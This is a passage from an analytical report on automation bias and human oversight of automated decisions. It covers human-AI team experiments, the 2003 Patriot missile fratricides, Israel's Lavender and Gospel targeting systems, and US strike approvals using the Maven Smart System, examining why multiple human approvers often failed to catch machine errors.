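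The second opinion made participants follow fewer of the AI's wrong answers but also reject more of its right ones, and their accuracy did not change significantly. These shifts were larger when the second opinion contradicted the AI more often, which it did on 70 per cent of the reviews in the most extreme condition. Since the AI was right on 75 per cent, those second opinions could have been right at most 55 per cent of the time, yet participants were still influenced by them. The results were similar when the researchers described the second opinion as another AI's.

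A further experiment let participants request a second opinion. Those who did followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones, though only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. The nurses who chose when to ask for a second check also seemed to benefit, but in both cases those who asked may have differed from those who didn't. Lu and colleagues' participants also made little effort. In the first experiment, they spent a median of 176 seconds on the whole session, which included 20 reviews of nearly 300 words each.

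Berger and colleagues propose that a person and a machine answer independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. In simulations using existing judgements, they found this 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) compares the same procedure with a majority vote among people and finds it up to 10 points more accurate, with at least 28 per cent fewer human decisions.

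The gain came entirely from cases in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than advised individuals, because both people had to reject a wrong answer to stop it. The second person did so only 47 per cent of the time, perhaps because cases the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. The procedure was still more accurate on average because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time. However, it could be more dangerous where wrongly accepting the AI's answer does far more harm than wrongly rejecting it. The simulation also assumes that the first person works just as hard when somebody else will settle disagreements, which the hospital trial gives reason to doubt.

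*Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams* (Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of an outside human approver in a criminal-justice task with 239 people. Accuracy was typically no better with the approver or with the other measures tested. People who had first seen the AI make a run of correct decisions did poorly when it erred.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, warn that agreement among reviewers may overstate the quality of their work if they all saw the same AI suggestion. The shared suggestion is another possible source of common-mode failure. In their experiment, 2,784 people worked separately and accepted more wrong suggestions when rejecting one meant extra work. A form that requires a written reason for refusal but only a signature for approval could have the same effect.

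### Higher stakes and trained people

A wrong answer in Chiang's experiment cost a participant 40 cents and had no effect on any defendant. Higher stakes might make people check more carefully, but they often come with time pressure. Beck and colleagues found that bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, though a small bonus is a poor test of how people behave when a mistake could kill someone.

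Evidence on professionals working in teams is scarce. The Decoder reports that in a field experiment at Procter & Gamble, teams using AI did not do significantly better than individuals using it. Participants developed product ideas, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether a colleague helps catch a machine's errors.

The closest military experiment tested people individually, with no partner to rely on or superior to defer to. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a hypothetical target. Each cadet answered first, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change the answer. The cadets showed less automation bias than members of the public of similar age and education. Military training may be the reason, but the public took the survey earlier, when people had less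 experience of AI.

Kahn and colleagues also describe a crew that made the opposite mistake. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and substituted their own.

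## Patriot missile crews in the 2003 Iraq war

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Both times the Patriot's software had falsely reported an incoming enemy missile, and people who could have held fire did not. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his plane, but nobody was hurt.

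### How a Patriot battery fires

The Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. Each battery has a radar, several launchers and an engagement control station, where the crew watches the objects the radar tracks. A battalion coordinates several batteries through a command centre, where an officer, the tactical director, gives the orders. Above the battalion, an Air Force authority gives permission to engage, but in 2003 a battery could fire in self-defence without it.

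The Patriot's software labels each track as, for example, an aircraft or a ballistic missile. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises the launch, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who has worked with the system for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, which was built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely, and the Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles.

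### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at the battery. The battery sent a coded signal to the object's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which is meant to answer such signals, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. It fired, killing both men in the Tornado instantly.

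The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry. The Board found that the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad because the programmers had based them on missiles available anywhere in the world rather than on those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met the criteria when it began to descend.

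The software already counted the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the failed query seemed to confirm the symbol without adding new evidence. The Board concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery also had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Board thought this made the accident more likely, although the codes would have helped only if the fault had left that mode working.

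The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and had no wider picture of the aircraft in the area. The Board thought that a wider picture would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly. The self-defence rules did not require headquarters to approve the launch, and nothing in the published summary indicates that anyone there knew about the track before the launch.

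If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting would also have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders added a safeguard, apparently to get a second look at each target. According to Hawley, batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". The safeguard was in force on 2 April, when Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew his F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier.

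The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. A battery reported an Iraqi missile to the command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and judged itself to be the target. Operators at all three sites became "increasingly confident" that they were seeing the same missile.

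Their agreement was probably very weak evidence that the missile was real. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that when Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks, known as ghost tracks. Hawley also attributes the false track to radar interference. If they are right, the second battery's radar may have helped create the false track that its crew then confirmed.

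Suppose that after the first report a real missile and a false track were equally likely, and that a second battery was 20 times as likely to report a missile when there was one as when there was not. An independent second report would raise the chance of a real missile to 95 per cent. If the same interference always misled both radars, the chance would stay at 50 per cent.

Accounts of the final order differ. According to The Washington Post, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley writes that the tactical director said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The director did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. According to Central Command's summary, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which fits Hawley's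 version. But the article also quotes a line that the staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which suggests that they meant to fire.

If Hawley is right, the safeguard made the accident more likely. Preparing to fire and firing should have been separate decisions, but in automatic mode the order to prepare also served as final approval to fire. The interceptor flew towards a nonexistent missile, and its seeker found White's plane.

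An operator could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so, arguing that he had enough evidence by then. Hawley thinks the board was judging with hindsight, and Central Command decided not to discipline anyone.

Some people in the field knew that the system produced false targets. In an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a CBS reporter describes operators in a command post staring at their screens when a technician from Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting at them not to shoot. The technician evidently had some reason for doubt that did not appear on the operators' displays.

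### What the investigators blamed

Three reviews overlap substantially but stress different causes. The RAF Board examined only the Tornado. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the whole war and published a short summary of a classified report. Hawley led a study for the Army in 2004 and describes it in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007).

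| Cause | RAF Board of Inquiry | Defense Science Board | Hawley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Criteria too broad for the threat from Iraq | Software and displays a poor match for the war | Tests had revealed misclassifications that nobody fully fixed |
| Identification | Faulty IFF on the Tornado, missing codes at the battery | Encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as it had in exercises | Software and crew together not reliable enough |
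| Communications | Battery cut off from the wider air picture | Systems did not share tracks, and some battalion links were weak | Not a main theme |
| Training | Crews learned to trust the system, not to spot false alarms | Operators learned to trust the software | Rote drills, with inexperienced people in key posts |

Central Command blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's IFF failure and found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF Board also counted that failure as a cause, but five of its eight contributory factors concerned the Patriot's software, rules, training or operation.

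The Defense Science Board's figures show why trusting the software was riskier than it seemed. American Patriot units made 11 engagements during the war, nine against enemy ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of their engagements were against friendly aircraft. The risk looks much smaller when measured against the roughly 41,000 sorties that coalition aircraft flew, because two mistaken shootdowns is about one in 20,000 flights. The crews engaged no real anti-radiation missiles, only the Tornado that had been mistaken for one.

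### How far automation bias explains the shootdowns

Hawley's 2007 report attributes the accidents partly to automation bias. He writes that the organisation had encouraged its crews to trust the machine without question. Operational tests had shown that the software confused different kinds of target, but this information did not reach the training courses. He warns against blaming the operators, who did what the Army had taught them.

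Hawley's study is better evidence about the Army than about the operators. His team read the inquiry documents, interviewed staff and watched crews train, but the general who commissioned the work did not want another reconstruction of the operators' actions. Hawley had warned the Army about relying on the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, so his explanation is more than hindsight. But having made that warning may have inclined him to see the accidents as the ones he had predicted.

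A commission error requires available information that contradicts the machine, and the Tornado crew seems to have had very little. The symbol, the flight profile and the IFF silence all supported the machine's classification, and the crew lacked the wider picture that might have contradicted it. The F/A-18 may be a clearer case, since the Army board thought there was enough evidence to abort, but Hawley does not describe that evidence.

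Ding argues that even experienced crews could have done little, because they had too little time and information to overrule the software. He mainly blames the way the Army bought the system, with operators trying it out only when it was too late to change the design. For the Tornado, the RAF Board's finding about delay partly counters his claim that crews could have done little. A more sceptical crew would only have needed to hold fire until the label changed, without working out what the object was. Whether it could have risked waiting depends on how long the change would have taken, which the Board does not state.

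None of these findings supports social loafing as an explanation. The investigators did not report that anyone checked less because a colleague was also checking, and unlike some of the experiments with two-person crews, they had no solo crews for comparison. The Tornado battery was almost cut off from the people it might have relied on. In the F/A-18 case, the operators were busy exchanging reports that misled them. The general who commissioned Hawley's study did complain of a "lack of vigilance", but he was describing nearly 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic, which would also wear down a person working alone. Some loafing may have gone unnoticed, since the inquiries were not designed to detect it.

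Adding people gave little protection because they all relied on the same software and on radars vulnerable to the same interference. Someone with another source of information, such as a controller who knew where the Navy's planes were, could have provided more protection.

### The Navy's approach with Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system can do much the same as the Patriot, including firing by itself unless somebody intervenes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how the Army used the Patriot with how the Navy used Aegis. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default. The Navy preferred human decisions, and several trained sailors took part in identifying each track, even when Aegis could identify it automatically.

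Kahn and colleagues also write that in some of the 2003 incidents the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. This fits the RAF Board's description of a crew deciding to fire on the Tornado, but not Hawley's account of the F/A-18. If a crew approved whatever the software proposed, semi-automatic mode would have made little difference.

A 1991 Navy training manual quoted in the report also warns that IFF equipment may malfunction. It advises getting as many aircraft as possible to look at an unidentified contact, which would bring in information from outside the system. But it adds that if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew following that rule with a minute to decide would probably have fired on the Tornado too.

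The Navy's approach did not prevent the *Vincennes* disaster, which killed 290 people. Kahn and colleagues attribute it to the crew, but Ding puts more of the blame on the display. Aegis showed the airliner's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different moments. By one reconstruction, the computer also gave the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier. Sailors who asked about the old number would have seen a descending aircraft. If so, several of them could have agreed on the same mistake, as the Patriot operators did.

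The comparison does not establish which approach is safer. It covers one disaster under one approach and two under the other, in different wars, and does not include error rates for similar amounts of friendly traffic.

### What changed after the shootdowns

The first change came after the F/A-18 was lost, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. According to Hawley, ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for getting authorisation to be practical, so the order in effect took the Patriot out of combat. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the rule was never tested in that war. The Air Force still held this authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

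The Army then accepted that the system could be wrong. It added oversight to the chain of command and used incidents like those of 2003 to train crews to query the system about its classifications. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure and an IFF check with a controller after each take-off.

Hawley thinks the Army's changes fell short. Training was not much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they were fully proficient. In operational tests of later Patriot software, similar mistakes still occurred, particularly when crews faced situations they had not practised.

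## Israeli approval of targets nominated by Lavender and Gospel

Israeli intelligence officers who approved strikes on suspected militants in Gaza in late 2023 were mostly working through a list of names that could wait, whereas a Patriot crew had about a minute to decide because a real missile would have hit it. One officer has said that he spent about 20 seconds on each name. The Israeli military denies that its procedures allow this. Both sides say people approved the strikes, but they disagree about how much those people checked.

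### What the two systems do

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Israel's military (IDF, 2024) confirms that it first used the system in an operation in 2021, and describes it as a tool that merges large data sets and suggests objects for an analyst to look into. Aviv Kochavi, a former military chief, said that Gospel produced 100 targets in one day in May 2021, whereas the army had previously produced about 50 in a year. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) notes that these figures count nominations, not strikes.

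Lavender nominates people as targets. Abraham (2024) revealed the system in April 2024 in *‘Lavender’*, published by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, told him that it rated almost everybody in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned the characteristics of known militants, then searched for those characteristics in the rest of the population.

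A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine for nominating targets. Its examples of suspicious characteristics include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. They also include often changing phones or addresses, which civilians fleeing bombardment do too.

The computer scientist Rainer Rehak, interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, says that the software uses positive-unlabelled learning. Such software learns from known members and from many people whose status is unknown. Without confirmed civilians to test it on, its developers can't easily tell how many civilians it marks by mistake, so someone has to investigate a sample of its choices.

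Someone also has to choose the rating above which a person becomes a potential target. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that officers lowered this threshold on days when targets ran short. Four of the six officers said the list held 37,000 people at its peak.

The IDF says Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. In its April 2024 reply, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. This is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre. He described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold. He also said people make the final decisions, and he did not name Lavender. The lecture is therefore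 good evidence that the army had a ranking tool, but the claim that this tool was Lavender rests on the anonymous officers' accounts.

### Two accounts of the approval chain

Before the war, according to Abraham's sources, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer first had to "incriminate" the person, which meant cross-checking the evidence of his rank and finding out where he lived and when he was there. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a legitimate target for such strikes. Officers could not investigate tens of thousands of people this way, so they turned to Lavender.

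The IDF describes a longer approval chain, which it says applies to every target. The table compares it with the process Abraham's sources describe for low-ranking suspects in the first weeks of the war.

| Step | The IDF's account | The anonymous officers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Software points an analyst to relevant intelligence | Lavender marks everyone above a chosen rating |
| Analyst's check | The analyst independently examines the basis for each target | An officer confirms that the person is a man |
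| Intelligence approval | An authorised intelligence officer approves each target | The army approves Lavender's lists in general, about two weeks into the war |
| Locating the person | Officers take feasible precautions before each strike | Software alerts an officer when the person enters the family home |
| Civilian deaths | Officers assess each strike separately | Up to 15 or 20 expected deaths are acceptable for each junior suspect |
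| Decision | A commander decides after hearing legal and other advice | Permission follows if the man is on the list and the deaths are within the limit |

Both accounts could be partly true. The IDF's statement describes what its rules require, but it does not address whether commanders relaxed them in October 2023 and gives no figures for how long analysts spend on a nomination or how many they reject. Written rules are weak evidence of practice. On the Sydney children's wards, for example, nurses almost never did the independent checks that hospital policy required.

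The IDF also denies that the software selects targets autonomously, but Abraham made a weaker claim. His sources described officers approving the software's choices with little scrutiny. UPI (2024) reports a more relevant reply from Nadav Shoshani, a military spokesman, who said that every intelligence target needs the approval of an intelligence officer and a field commander. If so, at least two people approved each target, but neither necessarily looked at the evidence that the man was a militant.

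The officers' account has weaknesses too. All six are anonymous, and some details come from only one or two of them. The 20-second review is B.'s description of his own work, but *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını*, a report by Turkey's state broadcaster TRT Haber, presents it as the army's average. As intelligence officers, they also might not have known what a commander or a lawyer did with a target afterwards. But they had used the systems themselves, and several described their own part in killing civilians, which gives them little obvious reason to exaggerate.

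The documentary *NAZA*, named after the army's Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage, has since added testimony from 24 anonymous soldiers and intelligence staff. Abraham co-directed it, so it is not fully independent of his earlier reporting. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the testimonies cover different subjects, and mentions one interviewee who describes an AI system for identifying Hamas operatives. So not all 24 people describe how officers used Lavender.

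In The Times of Israel's *‘NAZA’ director accuses Israeli media of ignoring Gaza civilian deaths* (2026), Abraham says that the film's makers verified the interviewees' identities and the cases they discussed, and that editors at The Guardian had access to the raw material. He was answering the Israeli journalist Raviv Drucker, who had told him in a television interview that soldiers' testimony in Drucker's own reporting had sometimes proved inaccurate or impossible to verify. According to Diario TI's *Qué se sabe de la tecnología que Israel usa para elegir objetivos*, Shlomi Ben-Meir of CAMERA, an organisation that campaigns against what it considers anti-Israel coverage, complains that nobody can match the claims to particular orders or strikes. This does limit the evidence, although the army holds the orders.

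### The sample behind the 10 per cent

Abraham's sources said that intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. Nobody outside the army has audited that figure. After the check, the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence. If the rate held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 were on the list by mistake.

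Chance would not have distorted the measured error rate much. With a sample of 300, the true rate would probably lie between 7 and 13 per cent. The larger problem is that the sample described the list only as it stood at one time. Suppose Lavender had marked 20,000 people, 90 per cent of them correctly, and officers then lowered the threshold and added 17,000 more, 70 per cent of them correctly. The mistakes would rise from 2,000 to 7,100, or 19 per cent of the longer list. Officers who still trusted the 90 per cent figure would have been relying on a check of the original, shorter list.

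Abraham also describes the result in two ways, first as accuracy about a person's "affiliation with Hamas" and later as the share who belonged to its military wing. These standards differ because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police and civil servants. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the people checking the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted some people like these as correctly identified.

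A strike could also hit the wrong person even when Lavender had correctly identified a militant. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. Checking whether the phone's original owner belonged to Hamas would not reveal the error, and the strike would kill whoever now carried the phone. The share of strikes on the wrong man could therefore have been higher than 10 per cent.

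Sampling is a reasonable way to measure how often a machine fails, but it can't show which of the names outside the sample are wrong. The officers could have taken the result as a reason to check each name more carefully. If one name in ten was wrong, an officer who reviewed 50 a day would have had about five mistakes to find. Errors that common are much easier to look for than the rare failures of a nearly perfect machine, and a careful reviewer would have prevented many more errors than an operator in the Berlin control room could.

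### Twenty seconds for each name

According to B., the officer's remaining task was to check that the marked person was male, for example by listening to the person's voice. Hamas's military wing has no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. This check used evidence beyond the rating, but it could catch only one type of error. It might reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not to his brother. If women made up a third of the 3,700 people wrongly marked, the check would have removed about 1,230 and left about 2,470 men. Abraham's sources said the army had no procedure for detecting that these men had been wrongly marked.

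B. said he had "zero added value as a human" except as a stamp of approval. His description fits automation bias, since the rating replaced a look at the raw intelligence. But the sources say the army did not require officers to look and asked them, in effect, to treat Lavender's selections as orders. Skitka's students followed wrong advice even though they had been told the gauges were always right, whereas the army, if the account is accurate, had made relying on the machine part of the job. Training officers about automation bias would not have helped much while that instruction was in force.

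Diffusion of responsibility is a more plausible explanation of the testimony than social loafing. None of the six officers is reported to have checked less because he expected a colleague to check, but they may have shifted responsibility to the machine. B. trusted the statistics more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and said that the machine "did it coldly", which made the work easier for him. He may have been right about the soldier, but he did not compare the machine with a rested analyst who had access to the file.

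Another officer defended the short review by saying there was no time to investigate every junior suspect. At 20 seconds each, reviewing the whole list would take about 206 hours. At an hour each, it would take 37,000 hours, which 100 analysts working 12-hour days could finish in about a month. At a full day each, it would take them a year. An army at war could have spent an hour on each name if it had accepted fewer strikes at first, but it probably could not have followed the full pre-war procedure.

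The army was under pressure to strike faster. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported that 1,500 targets had been struck, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. When told that the army did not have that many approved targets, he said he did not care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. The army said it had struck 15,000 targets by 10 November, or about 430 a day.

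Ben Daniel concludes that the killing could not have reached this scale without AI. GRIP (2025), a Belgian research institute, says the destruction might have been the same without it, since nobody can observe how the war would have gone otherwise. The cabinet exchange supports GRIP's caution, because a government that wanted buildings destroyed whether or not they were approved targets might also have loosened the approval rules for targets nominated by people.

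### Whether the analyst saw anything new

Even if everyone had followed the procedure the IDF describes, the analyst and the software could still have made the same error, a common-mode failure. The IDF says that an analyst reviewing a Gospel suggestion examines it in light of the sources behind it, and consults additional information "to the extent additional sources are relevant". An analyst who reads the intercepted call on which the software relied can notice that the software misunderstood it. But if the caller borrowed the phone, the analyst and the software will probably both attribute the call to the wrong man. The IDF is less specific about Lavender, saying only that a person's presence in the database cannot be the sole ground for targeting him.

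*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends corroborating a model's identification with other intelligence, such as phone signals or human sources. Phone signals would add little to a Lavender rating that was already based on phone data. A human informant who knows the man would add more, unless the informant's reports were also in the database.

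Facial recognition raises the same problem. The Lieber Institute at West Point, which studies the law of war, considers the possibility that Lavender receives matches from Israel's facial-recognition programme in Gaza. A wrong match could then raise a person's rating, and an analyst who found the match in the file might mistake it for separate confirmation. The Tornado's missing IFF reply misled the Patriot crew in a similar way, because the software had already taken it into account.

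Two systems can also appear to confirm each other. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) suggests that Gospel may be able to link a person of interest to a place, which in Gaza would often be the family home. If Lavender marked a man and Gospel then proposed his house, the second nomination would depend on the first. Gospel's ability to make this link is a commentator's inference, and Abraham's sources describe other software linking suspects to houses. In either case, the article is mainly concerned with whether an analyst did any further work after the machine's initial processing, since gathering data together is not the same as analysing it.

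### What the later approvers could check

Wolf's legal analysis helps explain why several people might approve a target when only one of them has checked the classification. Wolf argues that an army must verify targets at each stage of using such systems: deciding who legally counts as a target, classifying a particular person, and identifying and locating that person. A commander or lawyer who joins after the classification may examine a different question and assume that the man is a militant.

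The IDF says that officers from several professions review the intelligence on a target and give their views before the commander decides. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, they include air force operations staff and military lawyers. A lawyer may ask whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. If the analyst has mistaken a civilian for a militant, killing him brings no military advantage, but the lawyer won't discover the mistake by making this comparison. Because the reviewers divide the work, a second person doesn't necessarily check what the first one missed.

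After a name was approved, tracking software looked for the man. One program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when the man entered his family home. The alert gave new information about the location of a phone or person, but not about whether the person was a militant. It could also be out of date. Abraham reports that on several occasions a bomb struck a house when the target was not there, because officers had not verified his presence in real time. One source said that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative when the number of attacks fell. If that is true, a fairly junior officer could add people to the system without a second person agreeing.

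The strongest outside support for the officers' account concerns how many civilian deaths the army would accept. Two of Abraham's sources said that the army set a limit for each junior suspect, which one put at 20 and the other at 15. B. said that it was 15 in the first week, then fell to five and rose again. Diario TI reports that a New York Times investigation, which drew on more than 100 soldiers and officials, found that the limit for planned strikes rose from zero to 20 on 7 October. It fell to 10 on 5 November, and by late January 2024 almost all such strikes needed special approval. The dates and numbers do not match B.'s exactly, but both accounts describe the army sharply raising the limit when the war began.

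The IDF says that its officers assess each strike individually and never approve strikes by category. The Jerusalem Post accepts that the army sometimes sets a formula for acceptable civilian deaths per Hamas official, but reports that the formula is never meant to bring automatic approval. The remaining dispute is whether officers treated the number as a ceiling and still judged each case, or let it replace their judgement. Abraham's sources say it replaced judgement, with nobody weighing an individual suspect's importance against the people in his house.

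The estimate of how many people were in the house was unreliable. B. said that in the first week officers did not really count them, and Abraham reports that software later miscalculated the number of civilians in each household. A commander who compared that later estimate with the limit would have been relying on another machine's output. The later requirement for special approval involved a more senior person in more decisions, but the available reporting does not establish whether that person received better information.

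Some people in the chain could see the target live. The Jerusalem Post reports that air force staff sometimes diverted missiles already in flight when civilians appeared near the target. Live video can show a child walking into the street, which neither the list nor the estimate could have shown, but it would not reveal whether a man asleep indoors had inherited his brother's phone.

### Finding out about mistakes

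A reviewer can improve only if he learns which of his approvals were wrong. A source who had used Lavender told Abraham that the army treated mistakes "statistically", meaning that officers knew roughly how many there would be and went ahead without needing to know which strikes were mistaken. Another officer said that when a strike did not go ahead, he moved on to the next target because thousands more were waiting.

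TRT Haber's summary of Ben Daniel's article adds that the army recorded anyone marked by the algorithm and killed in a strike as a "terrorist". If so, its records would count people wrongly identified and killed as correct identifications, and would overstate Lavender's accuracy. The practice could also distort casualty figures. Israeli military officials estimate that the war has killed two or three civilians for every militant, according to The Times of Israel. If their count of militants includes men whom Lavender marked by mistake, the true proportion of civilians is higher.

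Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* that the military rejects the charge that it ignored the effects of its strikes. But an assessment after a strike can confirm that the bomb hit the intended house and that the man died, and still not establish whether he was a militant. That would take new intelligence about him, which the army would have to seek after he was no longer a threat.

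TRT Haber also relays Ben Daniel's figure of about 150 cases examined by August 2026, with no senior officer brought to trial. The number of cases is about 1 per cent of the number of targets struck in the first 35 days. Even thorough inquiries into so few cases would seldom have reached an officer who had spent 20 seconds on a name, and he would have had little means of learning that he had approved the wrong man.

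## American strike approvals and the Maven Smart System

American forces also require several people to approve a planned strike, and they have published more than Israel has about each person's role. In February 2026, they used this process to approve a target in Iran that was listed as a naval facility but was a school. Staff had prepared the target list with the help of AI.

### The steps in a planned strike

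The latest public version of the military's targeting rules is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the military updated the publication in September 2024 and April 2026 without making the new text public. A student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff lists six phases of targeting: setting objectives, developing targets, choosing a weapon, the commander's decision, the mission, and assessing the result. Most of the checks on a target come in the second, third and fourth phases.

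An analyst first builds an electronic folder on the target, recording what it is, where it is and what the enemy uses it for. Intelligence agencies then vet the folder, judging whether its intelligence is accurate. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online* lists the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images. The remaining steps mostly deal with questions other than accuracy.

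| Step | Main question | Does it test whether the target is what the folder says? |
|---|---|---|
| Target development | What is this object, and how does the enemy use it? | Yes, the analyst makes the identification here |
| Vetting | Is the supporting intelligence accurate? | Yes |
| Validation | Does striking it serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement? | Usually takes the identification as given |
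| Collateral damage estimate | Which civilians and buildings nearby might the strike harm? | Only by accident, if someone studies recent images |
| Legal advice | Is the strike lawful, and is the expected harm excessive? | Only if the lawyer asks for the evidence |
| Commander's approval | Is the gain worth the risk? | The commander can ask, but relies mainly on the earlier steps |

Two of the six steps are therefore meant to catch a mistaken identification. Vetting is the closest to a second check, but the agencies may be reading the same images and reports as the analyst. The manual that Popular Science describes also bars staff from vetting a folder that lacks at least minimal notes on collateral damage and on the intelligence that would be lost in the strike. This rule ensures that someone writes the notes, but not that they are correct.

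A target folder can also go out of date after everyone has approved it, for example if the barracks it describes becomes a clinic.

### From a detection to a nomination

The Maven Smart System is a targeting and planning platform that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the system combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one interface, classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike packages.

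A target can reach an approver through Maven in two ways. In the first, software scans incoming images and marks an object, such as a vehicle that resembles a missile launcher. A person reviews the detection and decides whether to put it forward, and the system sends it digitally to a unit that can fire. General John Cogbill of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps described this sequence at a conference that MeriTalk (2024) covered. In the second, the target comes from a database where people recorded it, sometimes years earlier, and Maven only helps to sort and rank it.

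Maven identifies objects correctly roughly 60 per cent of the time, according to Defense Department data cited by Military Times. A person who sees wrong detections every day has good reason to check the next one closely. An old database entry can also be wrong, but it is based on a human analyst's judgement and may not look uncertain.

*Building the Tech Coalition*, from Georgetown's CSET, describes how the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven with technology companies through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to the study, as quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, the goal is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. One person making all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each. In the study's best-known comparison, the corps used about 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that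 had more than 2,000. Twenty people sharing 1,000 decisions an hour would have 72 seconds for each.

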